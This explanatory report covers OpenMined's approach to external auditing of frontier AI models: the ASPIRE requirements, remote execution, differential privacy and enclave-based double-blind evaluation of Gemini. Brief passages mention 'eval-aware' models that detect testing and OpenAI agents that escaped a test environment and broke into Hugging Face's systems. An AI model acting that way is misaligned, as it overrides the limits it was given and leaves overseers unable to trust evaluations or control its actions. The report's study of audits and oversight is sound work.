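# Lacey Strahm and OpenMined on auditing frontier AI models without releasing them

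## The ASPIRE paper and the problem of access

Lacey Strahm works on policy at OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds open-source software for analysing data and AI models that their owners will not hand over. In 2023 she and nine co-authors published a paper on how outsiders should check frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, and she has given OpenMined's views on the subject to US government agencies. Outsiders want to test an AI company's models thoroughly, but the company fears that this will expose its trade secrets, its users' private data or the model itself. OpenMined believes the right software can remove much of this conflict.

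A company guards its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, most closely. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, and the company cannot take the copy back. Many companies therefore offer only structured access, which means controlled use of a model through an interface, without releasing the weights. A familiar example is an API, which lets other people's programs send the model questions and receive its answers. Privacy-enhancing technologies are methods for computing on information while limiting who learns what from it. A statistics office can use one to publish averages from tax records without exposing any taxpayer. OpenMined wants to do something similar for AI audits, so that an evaluator learns the answer to a question about a model and little else.

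### Strahm's role and writings

Strahm came to the subject through government data. At the Plaintext Group, a policy team at Schmidt Futures, she worked on reviving the federal open-data movement and helping agencies apply privacy-enhancing technologies, according to a biography from TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in Congress. Her degree in information science is from Columbia University.

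Strahm's current position is unclear. OpenMined's *Building a Framework for External Scrutiny of Frontier AI Models*, a summary of the 2023 paper, calls her Policy Lead, but OpenMined's policy team page lists her and Dave Buckley without titles. In 2026 OpenMined advertised for someone to lead the policy and research team, in *Director of Global Policy & Research*. "Policy Lead" is therefore safest as a description of her job when the paper came out. She was still writing for OpenMined in early 2026, when *Two Years In*, on its work with the US national AI research programme, appeared under her name.

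Andrew Trask created OpenMined and is its executive director. OpenMined's main product is PySyft, open-source software for submitting, approving and running code on assets that someone else holds. In August 2026, OpenMined announced in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that outside bodies had used the software to test one of Google's Gemini models.

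Few of the relevant texts are Strahm's alone. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) credit her as sole author of a response about models with openly available weights, submitted to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the US president on information policy. They also list her as a co-author of two technical pieces, each with more than thirty authors. One is a 2023 guide to auditing a model owned by someone else, and the other is a 2024 account of a trial with secure hardware. The posts under her name at OpenMined include responses to NTIA and to the White House science office, and a commentary on European rules for access to platform data. Most of these posts present the organisation's views.

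### Why outsiders have to check

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) is a short workshop paper. LLM stands for large language model. Eight of its ten authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The other two were Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence and Strahm. The whole paper is joint work, so no part of it can be credited to Strahm in particular.

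The ASPIRE paper starts from the premise that governing AI is partly an information problem. Users choosing a product, campaigners pressing for a standard and legislators drafting a law all need to know what a model can do, whether it reliably does what its developer and users intend, and how it affects the world. The paper calls such knowledge "close to a necessary condition" for good governance, though not a sufficient one, and finds it hard to imagine safe aircraft or medicines without similar knowledge.

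Developers know the most about their models, but Anderljung and colleagues argue against relying on what they report. A developer may misrepresent what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years while they held data showing that their products were harmful. It may also avoid looking for problems so that it doesn't have to fix them. Even an earnest developer would miss important flaws, because a large model might do so many things and its inner workings are so poorly understood. People with other skills and motives will find some of these flaws. Anderljung and colleagues use the term "external scrutiny" for auditing, research or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by people the developer does not employ.

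### Six requirements

The ASPIRE paper argues that bad scrutiny can be worse than none, because it reassures people. Its example is Enron, the American energy company whose external auditors failed to uncover and report a continuing fraud. It attributes the failure to the auditors' lack of independence from management, incentives not to criticise management, formulaic auditing standards, and an oversight committee short of expertise and resources. ASPIRE stands for the six things the paper argues effective scrutiny of AI needs: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise.

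An evaluator with a searching attitude actively looks for problems. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, make models easy to compare, but they go out of date quickly and a developer can build to them. Volkswagen did this with cars, designing them to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. Evaluators should therefore try to "break" a model, by drawing out unwanted behaviour, and to "stretch" it, by finding the upper limit of its abilities. The paper's policy appendix also suggests legal protection for good-faith testing, and setting several independent teams against the same model, with rewards for those that expose flaws. The Volkswagen comparison still holds. In 2023 the worry was that a developer would game the test. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also have to account for "eval-aware" models, which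 can detect that they are being tested.

Proportionality means that riskier models get more scrutiny, much as a new aircraft design gets a stricter review than a change to an old one. Nobody knows how capable a model is before testing it, so Anderljung and colleagues would have regulators predict its capabilities from earlier models, then tighten or relax the scrutiny as results come in. They also want scrutiny to continue throughout a model's life, because users often discover new abilities long after release, and a company that serves its model through an API can still add safeguards or withdraw it.

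An evaluation's independence depends on who selects and pays the evaluators, sets the questions and methods, grants access, and decides who hears the results. The ASPIRE paper says that whoever controls access holds a "de-facto veto power" over the whole evaluation. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, and OpenAI kept a large say over its scope, access and publication. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

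The ASPIRE paper counts money, computing power and above all time as resources. It blames the Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on a rushed certification, and recommends that current frontier models get at least six months of external scrutiny or red-teaming before deployment, with more as the risks grow. This matches the six months of evaluation that GPT-4 received before its release. The paper gives no other basis for the figure, although it notes that new drugs and aircraft can spend several years in testing. A later proposal, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), describes graded levels of outside access and calls for more than 20 business days only at the most experimental level, whereas six months is about 130 business days.

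Finally, auditing needs expertise from many places, because no single team understands every field a general-purpose model can affect. In some fields, such as biological weapons, the people who know enough may work for only a few government bodies and are hard to hire.

### What evaluators need to see

An appendix to the paper breaks "access" into nine kinds. The most basic is efficient sampling, the ability to put questions to a model automatically and in bulk. A failure that turns up once in ten thousand answers will escape anyone typing into a chat window. Evaluators should also be able to change how the system picks each word, because different sampling methods can bring out different behaviour, and to see the probabilities behind the choice. From these they can calculate two standard measures of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), the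 cross-entropy *H* and the perplexity are

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{H}$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Two further items concern what a model can do without its safeguards. Fine-tuning is extra training that changes a model's abilities or tendencies, and an evaluator who can fine-tune a model can learn the full range of what it might do. The base model is the version without safety training, and testing it shows what users could get if they disabled the safeguards. The ASPIRE paper adds that an API can provide this too, so evaluators do not need the weights for it.

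Access to model families and previous versions helps researchers estimate what the next model will be able to do. By comparing models that differ in size, data or training, they can work out scaling laws, the regular relations between what goes into a model and how well it performs. Developers often withdraw old models, and researchers can then no longer include them in these comparisons.

Model internals include activations, the numbers a model computes on the way from a question to an answer. They may help explain why the model behaves as it does. In 2023 the authors thought these methods were in their infancy. The evidence has improved since then, and how much internal access helps depends heavily on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out three audits, varying how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the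 auditing network was. For measuring how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people, extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off a model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four large language models, the crucial step was going beyond the output probabilities to a single hidden layer. The first two audits used small classifiers that the researchers had trained, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model. They do suggest that an evaluator should decide what question the audit needs to answer before negotiating access.

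Training data can give early warning of dangerous abilities and of the ways a model may fail. The ASPIRE paper concedes that an evaluator may not need the data itself if there is a good account of its sources, its composition and how the developer cleaned it. OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI have since tried a compromise, in which an outsider used PySyft to study a dataset that stayed with its holder. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the project.

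The remaining three items concern more than the model itself. Evaluators benefit from seeing all the components of the deployed system, because a product usually combines its core model with smaller models, other software and tools. Evaluators who test only the core model can misjudge what customers use. They also need data on the system's impact, which other companies often hold. A social media platform, for instance, is better placed than any AI developer to see whether machine-written disinformation is spreading. Finally, they need background information such as the training algorithm, the amount of computing power and the results of internal tests.

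Evaluators today get only part of this list. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide what access outsiders get, often giving them only an API, and access to internals, source code and training data remains "highly limited". Government institutes in the US and Britain, and a few nonprofits in pilot projects, have had deeper access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release.

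### The risk of leaks, and a short remedy

Anderljung and colleagues accept that companies have real reasons to worry about giving access. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, and a leak is irreversible. Someone may steal or leak the weights. Knowledge can also spread, and details of a model's training methods, size or capabilities make it easier for malicious actors to build something similar. This second concern conflicts with the paper's own list, which asks for several of those details under background information. Keeping the weights in-house does not remove the risk either. Goyal and colleagues point to research in which people used only an API to extract training data or to train a copycat model on the answers.

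The ASPIRE paper says little about how to solve the access problem. Its section on access tells policymakers and developers to balance access against security. One sentence there names structured access as a way to do this, borrowing a definition of it as "controlled, arm's length interactions with AI systems" through cloud-based interfaces. In the appendix of policy recommendations, one line asks policymakers to support the development of structured access tools and privacy-enhancing technologies. Elsewhere the paper suggests a privacy-preserving agreement for sharing social media data, citing OpenMined's 2023 auditing guide in support. It does not explain how any of these tools would work.

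That explanation comes from OpenMined's other texts. In 2023 comments to NTIA, OpenMined argued that privacy-enhancing technologies can resolve the tension between access and confidentiality by letting an auditor get answers to specific questions without seeing the underlying data or the weights. NTIA's March 2024 report cited the idea as a way to balance access with security. In the basic procedure Beers and Toner describe, a researcher remotely proposes a question, the model owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer without learning anything else about the owner's system.

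The owner's power of approval is the veto that the ASPIRE paper warns about when it discusses independence. The software can make it safer for a company to agree, which matters if fear of leaks was the obstacle, but it cannot help when the company does not want the question answered. Beers and Toner recognise this and want legislation as a backstop, to make owners comply with important research they would otherwise decline.

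Anderljung and colleagues leave the detailed design of a scrutiny regime to others. They expect that even well-designed scrutiny will miss some important risks and that people may put too much faith in a clean result. They also insist that developers remain responsible for safety even when outsiders check their work. Findings matter only if they change decisions, and for that regulators and the public may need more power over developers than they had in 2023. California has since added to that power with SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the law. Goyal and colleagues explain that it defines such incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test.

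## Running an auditor's code where the data is held

An auditor who wants to know whether a video site promotes violent clips needs only a few numbers. Calculating them usually means opening the site's logs, which also show who watched what and how the company ranks its videos. Trask, in a statement published on the website of US senator Chuck Schumer, calls this excess "collateral information leakage". He compares such an audit to searching every bag at the door of a venue for drugs, when a sniffer dog could find the drugs and leave everything else unseen. OpenMined's equivalent of the dog is remote execution, in which the evaluator sends code to where the data is held and gets back only approved results.

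Strahm put the idea to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in answer to its *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which was open for comments until 7 July of that year. OpenMined's *Response to OSTP on National AI Priorities* summarises her argument. It likens auditing to drug trials, which test whether people end up better or worse off for taking a drug and continue after the drug goes on sale. It gives the example of a film recommendation system, whose developers can see how much people watch but not whether they are losing sleep because of it. A sleep-tracking app might hold the evidence, but its owner has privacy and competitive reasons not to share it. Strahm's procedure therefore allows for other companies' data as well as the AI developer's own.

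### From mock data to a result

Strahm's procedure has five steps. The AI company hosts its system on a secure server, and third parties contribute data about the system's effects. Auditors write and test their methods on mock data, which is invented data in the same format as the real data. Once the methods are approved, they run on the real system and data. The auditors then receive answers to their specific questions and never see the raw records.

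OpenMined described this setup to Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, in a response to draft guidance on its information-gathering powers. The company being audited sets up two servers. A "high-side" server behind its firewall holds the real records, and a "low-side" server holds mock data that the evaluator can download. For example, the real table might have one row for each recommendation, with columns for the video, its category and the algorithm that chose it. The evaluator writes code to count the rows by category and algorithm, and corrects it on the mock table until it works. The company's staff then read the code, check that it does what the evaluator says, and run it on the high-side server. The evaluator receives only the table of counts.

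In the strictest setting described on OpenMined's *PySyft* page, no network connects the evaluator to the real data. An employee moves the code across the gap, and staff see every line of outside code before it runs. Reviewing code takes time, so PySyft also lets an owner approve some types of request automatically. OpenMined told Ofcom that an audit done this way takes hours to days, whereas building a special interface for one can take months. These are OpenMined's own figures, from its work with companies including LinkedIn and Reddit.

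Mock data can mislead researchers. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), which Strahm co-wrote, describes a study of LinkedIn's feed by outside researchers. The mock data was smaller than the real data and had a bell-shaped distribution with few outliers, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. The researchers ran into unforeseen problems and had to learn the real data's shape through repeated requests. Even so, Wagh and colleagues say the queries could not have succeeded without mock data.

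The evaluator also has to trust the company. OpenMined conceded to Ofcom that the basic set-up relies on the company running the code as submitted. The company also chooses which records to load, and could delete awkward ones first. Beers and Toner say future versions might guard against deleted logs.

### When several organisations hold the data

Federated analysis sends the same code to every organisation that holds relevant data. Each runs it locally and passes on a partial result, and a coordinator combines them. If the partial results are themselves sensitive, the coordinator should not see them either. One method Wagh and colleagues describe is secret sharing, in which each holder splits its number *x* into three random-looking parts that satisfy

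$$x \equiv x_1+x_2+x_3 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

and sends each part to a different server. A smaller modulus shows how this works. Working modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits), one holder splits 70 into 412, 893 and 765, and another splits 82 into 150, 377 and 555. The first server adds the parts it received and gets 562, the second gets 270 and the third 320. Those add up to 152, again modulo 1,000, which is 70 plus 82. No server has seen either number.

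Wagh and colleagues tried this on a network of 1,000 nodes, each representing a person with an average sleep score for the year. The system calculated the overall average in about 59 seconds, and would have returned no result if fewer than 500 nodes had taken part.

But an overall average would not answer Strahm's question about films. To find out whether people who follow the recommendations sleep worse, someone has to match each viewer in the film company's records with the same person in the sleep app's records. Cryptographic methods can in principle run any calculation on the matched records, but the two companies need a common way to identify people, and both have to agree to the study. The sleep-score test did not match records this way. OpenMined's pilot with social media platforms didn't either, and its report left further data sources for later work, according to OpenMined's *New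 Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*.

### The Dailymotion pilot

That pilot grew out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, technology companies and civil society groups formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Its members promised to examine whether recommendation algorithms steer people towards extremist material, but letting outsiders study the algorithms led to difficult negotiations over privacy and trade secrets. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's entry in a British government catalogue of auditing techniques, describes the first phase, which ended on 11 November 2023. OpenMined installed its software at LinkedIn and at Dailymotion, a French video platform, and four external researchers sent queries to both.

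At Dailymotion, the researchers asked whether the recommendation algorithms gave extra exposure to suggestive videos. Dailymotion already gave each video a "suggestiveness score", which combined signals of violence and sexual content. The platform loaded 10 million recommendation records, covering three algorithms, onto a secure server and gave the researchers mock data. The researchers proposed the topic and submitted their code with an explanation of what it would do. Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed every query by hand before it ran. Beers and Toner report that the algorithms "do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content".

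Wagh and colleagues do not repeat that conclusion, but they give more of the numbers. Dailymotion's main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores. The other two handled only videos scoring below 0.5, perhaps because Dailymotion was protecting advertisers or complying with regulations. The main algorithm gave 75% of its recommendations to the top 10% of videos. It had a Gini coefficient of 0.68, on a scale of inequality from 0, when every video gets an equal share, to 1, when a single video gets everything.

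The result about suggestive videos is narrow. It measures suggestiveness rather than extremism, and it relies on the company's own scores, so a violent video that the scoring system missed would have counted as harmless. The records also cover only what Dailymotion recommended and don't include what happened to the people who watched it.

The pilot is better evidence that the method works. Outsiders got answers from a live platform's data without seeing the records, and Beers and Toner say this avoided the need for extensive legal review. However, most of the evidence comes from OpenMined. Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia, who wrote the technical report, are all listed under OpenMined's name in the 2025 paper.

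### What an approved answer can give away

A reviewer will reject code that prints users' names, but may miss two questions that seem harmless separately but together expose someone. Suppose an evaluator asks how many users watched a video and gets 413. The evaluator then asks the same question, leaving out everyone who joined on 3 May, and gets 412. If only one person joined that day, the evaluator knows that person watched the video.

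Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding calibrated random noise to each answer. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and for any set *S* of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

Anyone reading the answer therefore learns little about whether a particular person is in the data. With ε = 0.5, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65, so an observer who thought the chance was 50% could raise that estimate to at most about 62%.

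The usual way to achieve this for a number is the Laplace mechanism. It computes the true answer *f(D)* and adds a random draw from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away on both sides:

$$M(D)=f(D)+\mathrm{Lap}(b),\qquad b=\frac{\Delta f}{\varepsilon}$$

Here Δ*f* is the sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the true answer. For a count of people it is 1. With ε = 0.5, the noise scale *b* is 2 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,b$, or about 2.8. Noise of this size hardly matters for a count of 1,000, but if the true count is 3, the published figure will be off by more than 3 over a fifth of the time and may even be negative. The noise also means that the difference between 413 and 412 no longer exposes anyone.

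Each further answer weakens the protection. Under basic composition the values of ε add up, so twenty such queries come to ε = 10 and the factor rises to about 22,000, which is hardly a guarantee. Data owners therefore set a privacy budget, which is a cap on the total ε. Keeping all twenty counts within a total of 0.5 would leave each with ε = 0.025 and noise with a standard deviation of about 57. An audit of how a platform treats small groups would soon reach the cap, and so would an evaluator who has to keep asking questions because the mock data was misleading.

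LinkedIn required differential privacy in the pilot. OpenDP, which makes the open-source library the researchers used, says that LinkedIn's data managers set a privacy budget for each query on about 70 million rows. Each row was the top post in somebody's feed during one session, so a frequent user could appear many times. Adding or removing one person's data could therefore change a row count by much more than 1, and hiding that person completely would take more noise or a limit on rows per user. Large patterns were still visible. Technology, finance and law were two to three times as prominent on LinkedIn as in US employment. Wagh and colleagues treat this as evidence of algorithmic bias, but it could reflect who uses LinkedIn.

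The sources are less clear about whether Dailymotion used differential privacy. Wagh and colleagues say it chose manual approval instead, but they also call the calculation of its Gini coefficient differentially private. The British catalogue entry describes differential privacy for queries in general and doesn't distinguish between the two platforms. Manual review is the only protection the sources clearly establish for the finding about suggestive videos.

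Differential privacy protects the people in the data but not the company's trade secrets. Noise that hides one viewer among millions barely changes the figure for each algorithm's share of traffic, and that figure might be as useful to a competitor as it is to an auditor. To protect those secrets, the company still has to rely on reviewing the auditor's questions.

Google already uses differential privacy to study how people use one of its AI products. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how it analyses transcripts from the Recorder app on Pixel phones, using only those from users who have opted in. A language model sorts the transcripts by topic inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read. The system counts the topics, adds noise, and releases only the noisy totals to Google. In the paper's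 example, ε is 1 for each user, however many transcripts that user contributes. Outsiders can inspect the code, but Google chooses the questions and gets the answers, so this is not an external audit. The method is relevant to audits because even a question designed to single out a user would reveal almost nothing about that person, so nobody has to vet each question for privacy.

### The owner's veto

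Dailymotion chose the data, supplied the score at the centre of the study, and could have refused any question. This control is hard to reconcile with the independence recommended in the ASPIRE paper. OpenMined's catalogue entry criticises the special interfaces that companies build for auditors, because they let a company decide which audits are possible. PySyft accepts a much wider range of questions, but the company still decides which ones run.

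Remote execution makes some refusals harder to justify. If the code returns five totals with noise added, the company can hardly cite its users' privacy as a reason to refuse. Beers and Toner go further and say that owners can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses". This is too strong for intellectual property, since the answer itself may be what the company needs to keep secret. Automatic approval would help a little when a company fears an embarrassing answer, because the company would have to set the approval rules before seeing the question. But it would still choose those rules and the privacy budget.

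Beers and Toner want a legal backstop, and they cite as an example the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give internal data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. Under such a law, a public body would decide which questions should be answered, and software like PySyft could deliver the answers. As they describe it, the bill covers social media companies, so covering AI developers would take a separate law. They also want the law to protect auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions.

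Britain's Online Safety Act already lets Ofcom require online services to carry out tests. OpenMined urged the regulator to use remote execution for these tests and to audit services routinely. It argued that if Ofcom reserved audits for complex cases, most would come only after a service had done significant harm.

Requiring an audit by law does not guarantee a good one, because the auditor still needs a practical way to examine the records. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires large platforms to undergo independent audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares the audit reports on a rule that gives users control over their recommendations. YouTube's auditors, EY, said they had inspected the recommendations before and after changing the settings, and found that users' choices took effect. TikTok's auditors, KPMG, could not confirm this for the whole audit period,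 because they "could not obtain sufficient evidence" about all the changes to the system.

The 2026 proposals for frontier AI focus on the terms of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out three levels of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support. The levels range from questioning a model and seeing its outputs to full access to its weights and training data. They rate the security risks of each type of access and assign the precautions to developers, evaluators or both. A developer using such a scheme would have to explain which risk justified refusing access. The framework does not define how much access is "sufficient", although signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to providing sufficient access.

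The US government's work with OpenMined also concerns methods rather than duties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the partners will use PySyft and its successors to study evaluations with confidential data, models or tests, and the results will inform voluntary standards.

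*Frontier AI Auditing*, led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), would give developers less control over the terms of an audit. Auditors would choose their own measures, widen their inquiries as problems emerged, and get more access when an audit was meant to provide more certainty. They would also disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. Basic remote execution cannot meet the highest level, because the company loads the data and runs the code itself.

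## Testing a model when both sides have secrets

Remote execution hides a company's records from the evaluator, but the company's staff read the evaluator's code before they run it, so the evaluator can't keep anything secret from them. That may be tolerable in a study of video recommendations, but it can spoil a test of a language model, because a developer who has seen the questions may train the model on them, even by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) raises this objection to OpenMined's 2023 auditing guide, among other proposals. Bucknall and Trager had earlier written the ASPIRE paper with Strahm.

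### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall and colleagues say a privacy problem exists when one party needs information for an evaluation and the other wants to keep it private. The problem is mutual if each party needs something the other wants to hide. "Information" here includes access to a model or dataset, as well as assurances, such as proof that private material has stayed private.

Owners guard a model's weights, architecture (its internal design) and training methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic advances, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a leaked architecture could greatly help a competitor. Training data is expensive to assemble, and it may contain users' private information or expose the owner to copyright claims.

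Evaluators keep their questions and methods secret. Once a question has leaked into training data, a correct answer no longer shows what the model can do with new material. In fields such as cybersecurity, the questions may themselves be dangerous. An owner who knew the methods could also game the test. For example, if a test of a content filter counted only the share of harmful messages it caught, the owner could raise the score by making the filter flag nearly everything, even though this would make the filter worse. Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the running time and the air pressure, all of which matched the published procedure. Bucknall and colleagues add that an AI developer wouldn't need anything so sophisticated, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

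The owner doesn't directly need to read the questions, but it may want assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling secrets safely. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the test, which exposes the questions. Most outside tests run through the owner's API, where the owner could record everything. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep logs, but an evaluator has no clear way to check. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

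Evaluators also have little bargaining power while testing is voluntary. Illinois will change this somewhat. Starting in 2028, its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Carly Tryens of AVERI argues there that such rules require security and privacy but include little guidance on how to achieve them.

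Some people think owners should see the tests. After the evaluation group now called METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that owners often know best how to test their own models, but reply that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from more access to the model and more information about it. Evaluators would waste some time rediscovering what the owner already knew, but the extra independence might be worth it. Owners resist giving deeper access, however, so evaluators would need a way to get it without exposing the model. One candidate is a secure enclave.

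### How an enclave keeps a secret

A company that rents out computers can in principle read everything on them. It can also run a different program from the one it promised to run. An enclave is meant to prevent both, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a separate key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Someone who copies the memory from outside should get only scrambled data.

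The evaluator can't tell from encryption alone which program is running. To identify the program, the system measures each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Measuring a layer means computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the layer changes. Each layer measures the next before handing over control. The chip signs the full set of hashes, and this signed report is called the attestation.

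Before sending any questions, the evaluator checks the signature and compares every hash with the expected value. If any hash is wrong, the evaluator sends nothing. The report must include a random number the evaluator has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. It also contains a public key the enclave created at start-up, which lets the evaluator open an encrypted connection to that enclave only. The model owner makes the same checks before sending the weights.

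A hash is only useful if people know what software it identifies. Trask and colleagues therefore want open-source software with reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the published code gets an identical file and hash. A single honest outsider who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for those. The guarantee also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude against the user.

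### Hiding the code as well

An enclave normally protects one customer from the cloud provider. In a double-blind evaluation, two customers share the machine and need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program and load it into an enclave. Both check the program's hash and send in their balances. The program then outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down.

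This works because both millionaires can read the program. But an AI company may not want outsiders to read the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading code. The proposed solution relies on even secret code being made of elementary operations that are not secret. A neural network mostly adds and multiplies arrays of numbers, using open-source libraries such as PyTorch. The code's owner can therefore black out sensitive passages while a tool called syft-restrict checks that they use only operations on an agreed allowlist. The list excludes anything that could send data over a network or write it somewhere it could leak from. An evaluator can then approve code without reading all of it, knowing that the hidden parts cannot leak the questions.

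The evaluator's hidden code needs a stricter list because the evaluator may receive the results. If the grading code copied the model's weights into those results, it would leak the weights without using the network.

An allowlist restricts where data can go, but it doesn't show what the hidden code computes. Using only permitted operations, an owner could load a more cautious model than the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues worry about such swaps and suggest giving each model version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. In their evaluation of Gemini, Trask and colleagues don't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use.

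### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined first tried the idea in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It was effectively a rehearsal, since neither side put in anything secret. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential data.

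Each organisation supplied a mock version of its asset, and both had to sign the researcher's code. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and ran on Microsoft's cloud. It received the real assets over an encrypted channel, ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute 11 seconds. People spent the other 26 minutes 52 seconds, or 96% of the total, writing and approving the computation. A real evaluation would probably involve far more delay. The team had planned to measure how long each organisation took to obtain its internal approvals, but it published no figure. The 71 seconds are also a poor guide to the computing time a full benchmark on a large model would need.

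The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture. This did no harm because GPT-2 is public, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company would have had to reveal its own model's design in the same way.

### The Gemini evaluation

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which both sides had real secrets. AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. AVERI used a selection from a separate reserve that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran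 a second evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

AVERI's test ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU, according to the accompanying technical paper, which Strahm co-authored. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff then judged.

Neither the paper nor the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined give a safety score, the number of prompts or the time the tests took. The paper's figure for an enclave's computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the evaluation found anything important about Gemini's safety. The public evidence does show that organisations were willing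 to place confidential assets in a shared enclave, which the 2024 pilot had not established.

The choice of model made this easier. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had been generally available since July 2025, and Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest in its family. OpenMined calls it "frontier-class", which somewhat overstates its capabilities.

### Could Google have seen the prompts?

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts," but the technical paper doesn't support so strong a claim. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some proprietary code went into the enclave without full inspection or an allowlist. Google's operating system for the enclave is open source, but its builds include private signing keys, so outsiders cannot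 reproduce them and compare the hashes. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues disclose all of this and say that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

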